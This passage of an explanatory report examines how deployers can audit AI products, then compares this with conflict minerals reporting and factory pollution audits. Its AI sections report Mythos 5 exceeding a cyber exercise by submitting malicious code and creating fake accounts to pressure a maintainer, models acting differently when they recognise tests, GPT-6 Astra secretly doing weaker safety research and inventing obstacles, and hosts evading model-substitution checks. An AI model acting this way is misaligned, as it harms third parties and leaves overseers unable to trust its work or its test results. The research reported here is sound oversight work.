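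Their method is cheap, at less than a dollar per audit. They sent the original model and the endpoint the same 20 to 25 prompts and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. For any two answers to the same prompt, they counted how many positions held the same character. Let *A* be the average match between two answers from the original, *B* the average between two answers from the endpoint, and *C* the average between one answer from each. The test statistic is

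*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the endpoint is running the original model, its answers are about as similar to the original's answers as those are to one another, and the statistic is close to zero. A large positive value means that the two sets of answers differ. To set a threshold, Gao and colleagues also calculated the statistic for pairs of samples that they knew came from the same model.

On a set of programming problems, larger differences from the original model were only moderately associated with larger gaps in accuracy, so a difference is not always a fault. Some differences were large, however. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang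 co-founded Together AI and states that nobody there saw the results before publication.

The test can also miss changes to a model. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, it typically caught a distorted model 77% of the time. A few hundred answers cannot reveal a change that affects one conversation in 100,000, so the insurer could get a clean comparison after an update that made the assistant more dangerous to a few claimants. But retraining often affects a model's behavior well outside the area it targets. When Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on computer code, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. An update meant for programmers could therefore also change an insurer's claims assistant.

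Most commercial models are closed, so customers cannot run the original themselves for comparison. The insurer can save the assistant's answers on the day of its safety tests and compare them with next month's. This detects a change but cannot establish which model was answering on the first day. The insurer can also compare a reseller's answers with those from the provider's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports such comparisons for three unofficial resellers. For one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically different from the official models' answers. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

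A dishonest host could also try to avoid detection. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered hosts that compress the model, send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise test questions and use the real model only for those. They found that tests based only on the text of answers have serious weaknesses against these tactics. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words works better, but many services do not show customers those probabilities.

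These tests can also lead to false accusations. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of cases in which a host had completely swapped the model, and only 8% of cases in which the host had slightly changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was using a different amount of reasoning. Its estimate of diverted traffic was much smaller in those cases than for complete swaps, which gives a careful auditor some way to tell the two apart. *AgentProv* (2026) adds that a provider's hidden instructions can change the text enough to make an honest provider appear to be cheating. For AI agents, there may be little text to compare, because many services return only the action when a model calls a tool. If a test raises an alarm, the insurer should first ask the software firm what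 it changed.

### Can a host prove which model answered?

In principle, a host can attach a cryptographic proof to each answer so that the customer can check that a particular model produced it, without seeing the model's weights. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the main obstacle is that existing proof systems give strong guarantees but can take hundreds of seconds to produce a proof. The paper proposes a lighter kind of proof.

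Proofs are getting faster to produce. One recent system can prove that answers came from Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, at about 86 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and the customer can check the proof in a few seconds. Proving a 300-token reply would still take about three and a half minutes, too slow for a claimant waiting in a chat window. Spreading the work over several machines makes it many times faster. The host could also produce proofs later for a random sample of conversations, enough to catch regular cheating. Another approach is to run the model on secure chips that can certify what software they are running.

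Leading commercial models are much larger than Gemma 3, so the insurer can't yet expect proofs of this kind from its supplier. If such proofs become practical, they will solve only the problem of secret substitution, because proving that the tested model gave every answer doesn't make the model any safer.

### Does the model behave the same way when somebody is testing it?

Advanced models can often recognise that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. Anthropic looks for such changes with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate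 of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changed behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the safety scores for the effect.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that Anthropic's researchers saw nothing malicious in an earlier model's better behaviour under observation, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but a model that behaves better when observed will get a test score that overstates how well it behaves otherwise, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

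More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A deployer may have an advantage over a laboratory here, because it can run real claimants' messages through the working product. But the insurer can't confirm whether the model recognised the test, because it sees only the assistant's answers, and those may not show it.

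### Why did newer models behave better?

In October 2026 Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about how much of an apparent safety improvement was real. The disagreement began with an accident in July, when the institute was testing how well models could break into a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

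In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models for the institute in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model received a cybersecurity task and a record of earlier failed attempts at it. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to a third party unconnected to the task. They also read its written reasoning to learn why it had not done so in the other runs.

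| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
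| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training may have contributed, and that UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

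Both sides had evidence. In its September study, Anthropic had found that more alignment training made a model less prone to "biased reasoning", or reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither organisation was certain of its own explanation. UK AISI's caution seems right, because Anthropic's result does not show how much of the fall from 60% to 1% or less came from training. To find out, somebody would have to make the newer models less aware of the test and see whether the attacks came back.

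The size of the improvement depends on the test, which is another reason for caution. In Anthropic's simulation of an earlier incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's test, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests used different scenarios and measured somewhat different actions, but a customer who had seen only one would have a very different idea of these models from a customer who had seen only the other.

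The last column of the table is also useful to deployers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too hard. It might attempt the attack on an easier target, and a more capable successor might attempt it on the same one.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that asking a model what it would do is a poor test of what it does. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of these additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Even after the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models the researchers tested also attacked in situations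 where those models had said an attack would cause harm.

These were all cybersecurity tasks with some safeguards switched off, and the researchers make no claim about other kinds of work. The gap between words and actions still gives the insurer a good reason to test how the assistant treats a distressed claimant instead of asking how it would treat one.

### Weaker work without notice

A model can also fail by doing poor work without saying so. OpenAI reported a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles in safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the others. An earlier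 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The model tended to do weaker work on tasks it had ethical doubts about, such as teaching another model to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepts that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

A customer looking at either set of results alone would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard. OpenAI found the gap only because it compared two versions of the same work. A deployer such as the insurer can do this too, by having the assistant analyse the same claim files twice, once to find grounds for paying and once to find grounds for refusing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as OpenAI's, the insurer would need about 500 graded items for each version. It would also have to suspect that this difference mattered,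 which was easier for OpenAI's staff because they had already seen the model behave strangely.

### What deeper access adds

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compared auditors with different kinds of access to a model. The researchers gave the model a hidden objective of pleasing the automated scoring systems that companies use in training, including by exploiting the systems' errors. They first trained it on documents describing such errors, for example a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded.

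Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity and tried to elicit its habits.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and one unsuccessful team. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. Most deployers have about the same access as the unsuccessful team, but less expertise and time.

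Some providers publish their models' weights, which gives any deployer part of what the successful teams had. The insurer, or a consultant working for it, could keep a fixed copy of such a model and be sure that it had tested the version it used. It could run millions of tests, paying only for the computing power. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add that open weights let auditors examine the inside of a model and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words. But a provider that publishes the weights may not publish the training data. If the software firm builds the assistant on an open model, the insurer may still know nothing about the firm's instructions and filters.

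Even complete access can leave important questions open. Anthropic had the weights, training records and full written reasoning of Mythos 5. During one of the four incidents in its September study, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tried to determine whether the model's internal state matched those statements, but the analysis only "weakly suggested" that in some cases it did not. Anthropic also found that a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, see transcripts and speak to its employees.

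### Testing the parts and testing the whole

The provider tests the model, and the software firm may test its filter and its search tool, but the finished assistant can fail even if each part passes. Suppose the model responds well to suicidal claimants by giving them a helpline number, and the software firm adds a privacy filter that deletes telephone numbers as intended. The assistant will then tell suicidal claimants to call for help without giving them the number.

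Neumann and Singh call such a chain of effects a "cascade". In their example, an employee tells her company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. One component looks up her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server then adds its emergency plan, and the language model writes a reply that suits a crisis. As a result, her passing stress is formally reported to her employer. No test of the language model alone would reveal this problem, because the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

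The provider can't test for such effects in advance because it doesn't know what each customer will add. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An assistant with five components and four possible settings for each has 1,024 configurations, and running 3,000 tests on each configuration would take about 3 million tests. Neumann and Singh illustrate their argument but don't measure how often cascades cause harm, so it is hard to say how much of a deployer's risk comes from cascades.

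The insurer can avoid most of this work by testing only the configuration its claimants will use, with the real filters and policy documents in place. Such a test would catch the missing helpline number if the testers thought to include a suicidal claimant. The insurer would still need the software firm's records to find out whether the model had left the number out or the filter had removed it.

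## What did conflict minerals reporting achieve?

A deployer can at least test an AI product, but a phone maker can't test a phone to find out whether its tin helped to pay for a militia, because smelting destroys the traces of where ore came from. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 nevertheless requires manufacturers to look into this. Section 1502 of the act covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the nine countries around it. Armed groups in eastern DRC earn money from these "conflict minerals", for example by charging miners to enter a mine. Congress expected public reporting to push manufacturers towards cleaner sources, which would cut the groups' income and so reduce the fighting.

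### How the law works

Section 1502 doesn't ban minerals from the region. It requires companies to look into where theirs come from and report what they find. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. Going by Ropes & Gray's *US Conflict Minerals Compliance in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, a phone maker would take these steps:

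1. It checks whether the rule applies. The rule covers companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States and that make products, or pay others to make them, for which any of the four minerals is necessary. A phone needs tantalum for its capacitors and tin for its solder.
2. It carries out a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", a good-faith effort to learn whether its minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, or from scrap. In practice it sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire.
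3. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it does due diligence on their source and on every company that handled them. It must follow a recognised framework, which in practice means the OECD's guidance on minerals.
4. By the end of May each year it files a document called Form SD and publishes it on its website. If it had to do due diligence, it attaches a conflict minerals report covering its products, the smelters it knows of, the countries of origin and its plans to reduce the risk.
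5. It hires an independent auditor only if it chooses to describe a product as "DRC conflict free".

The original rule required more audits. It also made companies list products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", but in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this violated their freedom of speech. The SEC then suspended the audit requirement for companies that don't call their products "conflict free", and nearly all have taken that option. Congress had told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to track the results. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) reports that only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 included an independent audit.

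Congress also told the Department of Commerce to assess the quality of these audits. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) found that the department had assessed none of the first ten and lacked the expertise to do so. Commerce later reviewed the 19 audits filed in 2016, then put further assessments on hold until the SEC revises its rule. The SEC has not done so, and in February 2026 Commerce again reported no further action.

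### What the SEC enforces in 2026

The SEC now enforces little beyond the first inquiry. In April 2017 its staff said it would not recommend action against companies that skipped the due diligence and the conflict minerals report. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms this relief still applies. A phone maker must still make a good-faith effort to find its minerals' country of origin and briefly describe that effort in Form SD. The staff statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could in theory enforce the whole rule at any time.

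Most companies have kept filing the full report anyway. Ropes & Gray attributes this to habit and to uncertainty about how the relief works, and one person in the industry told GAO that companies also fear losing business. Many private companies, which the rule does not cover, do similar work because their customers ask for it. Others in the industry told GAO that some companies that should file have stopped because they expect no penalty.

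The rule may not last. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 to approve a bill repealing it, according to wtfvote.us' *119-hr7085* (2026). In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to end, revise or waive it. They cited a 2015 estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, or roughly half a million dollars for each company that filed in 2014. They also argued that the rule drives American firms out of central Africa and leaves the minerals to China.

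### What companies could find out

Conflict minerals reporting showed that most companies could not trace their minerals. In *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, Yong Kim and Gerald Davis (2016) examined the first reports of more than 1,300 corporations. Almost 80% could not determine their minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could certify themselves conflict-free. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains were less likely to do so.

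GAO drew random samples of the filings over the following years. Its best-known figures are percentages of the companies that did due diligence, not of all the companies that filed.

| Filing year | Filers that did due diligence | Of those, could not establish the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 79% | 67% |
| 2022 | somewhat below 94% | 53% |
| 2023 | 94% | 62% |

The changes in the last column may reflect sampling error and different wording rather than progress followed by a relapse. GAO sampled 100 filings in each of the last two years, so each estimate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The margin on the difference between two such estimates is about 14 points, which is more than the nine-point rise from 2022 to 2023. For 2015, GAO counted companies that could not "confirm the source" of their minerals, while GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) counted those that could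 not determine whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours, which is an easier question to answer.

The group of companies behind the percentages also changed. In 2015 about a fifth of filers did no due diligence, and by 2023 almost all of them did some. If a company that used to stop after the first inquiry now does due diligence and still finds nothing, the failure rate can rise even though no company knows less than before. Companies that did due diligence but could not determine where their minerals came from made up about 53% of all filers in 2015 and 58% in 2023, again too close to tell apart. The number of filers also fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, and the companies that left may not have been typical. The safest conclusion is that in all three years, more than half of the companies that did due diligence probably could not determine the origin of their minerals.

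One clear improvement was that more companies could give at least a preliminary answer about where their minerals came from. After the first inquiry, 63% could do so in 2023, 14 percentage points more than in 2015, and GAO found this rise statistically significant. Most of the new answers were that the minerals *may* have come from the region. These answers are honest and give a company somewhere to look, but they don't show whether a militia was paid.

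In 2015, about 97% of the companies that did due diligence could not determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2023, 15% reported that they could, and all of them concluded that their minerals had not. None of the filings in GAO's 2023 sample identified a purchase that had funded an armed group, although UN investigators were reporting that armed groups still profited from the trade.

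Much of the trouble comes from supplier questionnaires, which an estimated 95% of filers used in 2023. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and electronic components can go back and forth between the same two or three factories before moving on. Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they sell, so a phone maker may receive a list that includes many smelters with no connection to its phones. Of the companies that sent a survey, 42% reported that some suppliers had not replied. Some distributors refused to answer, saying they did not make the product.

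### Why the industry checks smelters

The industry stopped trying to trace every part back to a mine and checked the smelters and refiners instead. Thousands of mines supply a few hundred of these plants, which supply manufacturers worldwide. A smelter is also the last place where anyone can connect metal with ore from a particular mine. GAO called smelters a "choke point", and the OECD has since applied the same idea to AI under the name "control points".

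The largest programme is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, run by an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Its auditors check whether a smelter buys only from sources that do not fund armed groups, and the initiative publishes a list of the smelters that pass. The phone maker asks its suppliers for the names of their smelters and checks them against the list. If a smelter is not listed, the phone maker can press its suppliers either to make the smelter join the programme or to buy elsewhere. An estimated 79% of filers used data from such programmes in 2023.

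This saves a lot of work, because one audit can serve hundreds of customers. It also explains why a phone maker may buy only from smelters that pass the audit and still report that it doesn't know the country of origin. Smelters regard their sources as a trade secret, so some programmes give customers only a risk category, or one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. Some of the 62% who could not establish origin in 2023 therefore probably had fairly good assurance about their smelters but weren't allowed to see the evidence.

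### Did companies buy more carefully?

*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov et al., 2024) found a large shift towards audited smelters. In the smelter lists that companies published, certified smelters rose from an average of 45% of a company's list in 2014 to 82% in 2018. After a smelter was certified, about 23 more companies named it as a supplier than otherwise would have.

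The first figure probably overstates how much companies changed. More smelters were passing the audit each year, so a phone maker's percentage would have risen even if it had kept all its old suppliers. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters, and those that did may have been the more careful ones. The second figure is better evidence because it tracks the same smelters over time, though it counts customers rather than tonnes of metal.

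Baik and colleagues attribute the change to concern for reputation. Companies whose filings attracted more readers later used a higher share of certified smelters. An extra 100 downloads of a filing was associated with an increase of 1.2 percentage points in that share, but the average filing had only 84 downloads a year, so this kind of public scrutiny can explain only a little of the 37-point rise. Pressure from business customers, who can cancel orders, seems a more likely cause, although the study did not measure it.

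### Where the method leaks

A smelter audit can be no more reliable than the evidence of where the ore came from. GAO found in 2016 that smelters generally rely on documents for this evidence, and that these documents can be forged. Ore often passes through several stages of processing, and dealers can mix conflict and conflict-free material at each one.

For tin, tantalum and tungsten, the documents often come from "bag-and-tag" schemes. Inspectors first visit a mine and confirm that no armed group controls it. Agents then seal its ore in bags with numbered tags, which stay with the ore until it is exported. The weak point is the tagging, because a tag shows where an agent attached it, which may not be where the ore was dug. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged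 as if they came from approved ones. UN investigators have also found smugglers using the schemes' paperwork to launder ore.

The schemes do catch some problems. One identified 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as serious enough to require immediate attention. But inspections are slow and expensive because many mines are remote and dangerous. According to a Congolese official, teams visited only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. A mine's approval can also suddenly become worthless when the front line moves. In December 2023 the UN investigators reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, where armed groups were widely interfering with the mines.

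Gold is much harder to control. A courier can carry a valuable amount in a pocket, and a refiner can melt it together with gold from anywhere. Exporting it legally from the DRC cost between 12% and 19% of its value in 2021, depending on the province, which gives traders a strong reason to smuggle. Most gold from small-scale mines leaves through neighbouring countries, usually for Dubai. Much of it ends up in jewellery in the Middle East and Asia, where Section 1502 doesn't apply, so the refiners who handle it have little reason to admit an auditor. Some smelters and refiners argue that they need not join the audit programmes because the SEC's rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers.

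### Did the law reduce violence?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2024 that the conflict minerals law had not reduced violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Its economists compared the territories that the law was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. They controlled for lasting differences between territories, shocks that hit the whole region in the same month, mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. They found no sign that the law had reduced the number of violent events or the chance that any would occur. They did find that violence had spread in territories with small-scale gold mines, but not in territories with tin, tantalum or tungsten mines. In a separate comparison with other poor countries, covering the period up to August 2015, GAO found no effect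 on the DRC's neighbours.

Earlier research had found even worse effects. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found that looting of civilians increased in the first years after the law, possibly because armed groups that lost mining income turned to robbery. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. He suggested that miners who lost their jobs had less to lose by joining a militia.

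The SEC objected to GAO's study on four grounds, which GAO summarises in its report:

- GAO blamed the SEC's rule for effects that belong to Section 1502 itself. GAO replied that companies and governments had begun to react as soon as Congress passed the law, so it had to start counting in July 2010.
- The statistics were flawed and opaque, and could not show causation. GAO answered that it had followed four peer-reviewed studies. It published its equations, changed how it measured exposure to the law and added a test that left out the rise in violence after 2017.
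- GAO cited studies selectively. GAO replied that the others were irrelevant or fell below its standards of evidence.
- The data on violence had limitations, since they depend on media reports and local observers. GAO agreed, pointed to a test it had run for the influence of its data supplier's main Congolese partner, and expanded its discussion of that test and of the data's limitations.

None of these changes made much difference to GAO's results, but the objection about timing still matters. In September 2010 the Congolese government banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces for about six months, and some foreign buyers avoided the region. Both happened years before any company filed a report. A study that starts in 2010 includes the effects of these events, as it should if the aim is to judge what the law did to people in the Congo. But it is a poor test of whether supply chain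 reporting works, because the ban and the boycott could have done most of the damage. The House letter relies on Parker and Vadheim's results, which cover only the years before companies had to report.

Baik and colleagues therefore started the clock in 2015, after the first filings. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and counted violent events in each between 2010 and 2019. Their main estimate takes three differences:

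(change near mines − change elsewhere, in the DRC and its neighbours) − (change near mines − change elsewhere, in the rest of Africa)

By this measure, the number of conflicts near mines in the DRC and its neighbours was about 35% lower after 2014 than it would otherwise have been. The chance that a square had at least one conflict in a given year was 3.3 percentage points lower. The effect appeared in countries with weak political institutions but not in democracies. Conflict near mines also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices, as one would expect if armed groups found their ore harder to sell.

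Conflict can fall in relative terms without any drop in violence. If a mining area has ten clashes a year before and after the law, while comparable areas elsewhere go from ten to fifteen, the method would show a fall of a third. Baik and colleagues acknowledge that conflict near the mines may likewise have stayed level instead of dropping. The mine locations they use are those of large industrial mines, so the small-scale mines where militias collect their taxes are mostly missing. The data also do not reliably separate the four conflict minerals from others such as copper.

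A second analysis by Baik and colleagues covers those mines in eastern DRC only. They report that conflict fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common and rose where gold mines were. For a territory with the average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, about 27, they put the reduction at 22.8%. But that figure leaves out the model's general rise of 10.7 percentage points in the monthly chance of conflict across all the territories the law affected. The 27 mines lower that chance by 8.2 points, leaving a net increase of 2.5 points. On these estimates, a territory without gold would need about 36 such mines before the chance of conflict fell. In a territory with the average 63 gold mines and none of the others, it would rise by 17 points.

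| Study | What it compares | When the law's effect starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | More and less exposed territories in eastern DRC | July 2010 | No reduction; violence spread near gold mines |
| Baik and colleagues, Africa | Areas near and away from industrial mines, inside and outside the region | 2015 | About 35% fewer conflicts, in relative terms |
| Baik and colleagues, eastern DRC | Territories with different numbers of small-scale mines | 2015 | Less conflict with more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines; more with gold |

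The two sides disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Neither provides good evidence that violence fell overall in eastern DRC, where the militias are, and both found that it grew around gold mines. Neither can rule out other causes, since several armed groups emerged or grew stronger in the same places after 2017 for reasons that had little to do with the US reporting requirement. Baik and colleagues give fairly good reason to think that there was less violence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines than there would have been without reporting. Their continent-wide figure of 35% is weaker support because it comes from a different kind of mine.

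In the working paper *Nothing Gold Can Stay*, Chang and Christensen (2023) studied the certification of individual small-scale mines and found that conflict was displaced from certified gold mines. This is direct evidence of what certification does at the mine, but it can't show what the American filings achieved, because certification also depends on Congolese officials and regional rules. The finding is still a problem for buyers, because a refiner could buy only from accurately certified mines while the fighting continued nearby.

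The level of violence may be too harsh a test of due diligence. Experts told GAO they would not expect the rule alone to reduce the fighting much, because armed groups have other sources of money. The rebel group M23 taxes households and crops, and in 2022 it was earning about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across a single border crossing. A fairer test is whether armed groups lost control of the mines. A 2023 survey by the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, found that militias, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 35% of small-scale tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, where tracing schemes are common, and at 55% of gold mines, where they are rare. Some of that gap surely exists because gold is more worth stealing.

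## What do factory and plantation audits detect?

Smelter auditors mostly read documents about mines they never visit, whereas an auditor in a clothing factory can try the fire doors, count the toilets and ask a machinist what she earned last month. This probably makes factory audits much more informative about plainly visible faults. But they often miss what managers want to hide, and they miss anything nobody asked the auditor to check.

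### An ordinary social audit

A social audit is a private inspection of working conditions at a supplier. A brand or retailer sets rules, usually called a code of conduct, for its suppliers, and an auditing firm checks whether a factory follows them. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 auditors, cites an industry estimate that auditing firms earn over $300 million a year from this work.

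Either the brand or the factory may order and pay for an audit. Human Rights Watch cites a study of a manufacturer that supplied 70 brands. In nearly half the cases the brand made the factory pay, and an audit cost between $645 and $3,700.

ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, by a Berlin group of human rights lawyers, describes how an audit works under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme that many European retailers share:

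1. The factory fills in a questionnaire about itself.
2. The auditors meet the managers, walk round the site, interview managers and workers, and inspect the files.
3. They hold a closing meeting and write a report with photographs.
4. BSCI enters the results in a database for its members, where they stay valid for three years.
5. If the auditors found faults, the factory must correct them, and the auditors return to check.

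The checklist covers wages, hours, child labour, forced labour, discrimination, unions, safety, waste and chemicals. A former representative of one European brand told Human Rights Watch that auditors get a day or two to cover all of this and probably see only what the managers bring them. Longer investigations can find much more. One at an Asian manufacturer took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands rarely pay for that unless the factory is already in the news or the United States is threatening an import ban.

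The report goes to whoever paid for the audit. The firms do not publish it, so the workers it describes cannot point out its mistakes.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on why auditors misreport comes from audits of factory pollution rather than labour conditions. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

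Under the rules, auditors needed scientific qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left about half under the old rules, and made four changes for the other half, chosen at random:

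1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
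4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took each pollutant and calculated

*d* = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / standard deviation of the re-check readings

An auditor's score is the mean of two averages of *d*, one over six water pollutants and one over three air pollutants. An auditor who matched the re-checks exactly would score zero.

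Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, which those plants' auditors did not expect. The engineers found 56% of readings within the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%, so about 29% of all readings were falsely reported as compliant. Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' and engineers' figures shrank to about five percentage points, a fall of roughly 80%.

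For airborne dust, many auditors seem to have written down a reading slightly under the limit, which looked compliant without looking suspiciously good.

| | Auditors' readings just under the dust limit (75–100% of it) | Re-check readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people.

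About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the others had less reason to clean up. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarge the average difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

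The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all four. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for that step. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency however good the re-checks are.

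Gujarat's regulator also had the power to penalize plants. In the year before the trial, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of them. More honest reporting would probably have had less effect if the plants had not risked such penalties.

### Which social auditors report fewer violations?

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, looked for similar patterns in labour audits. They obtained 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Each factory had at least two audits, so they could compare audits of the same factory under different circumstances.

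| Circumstance | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
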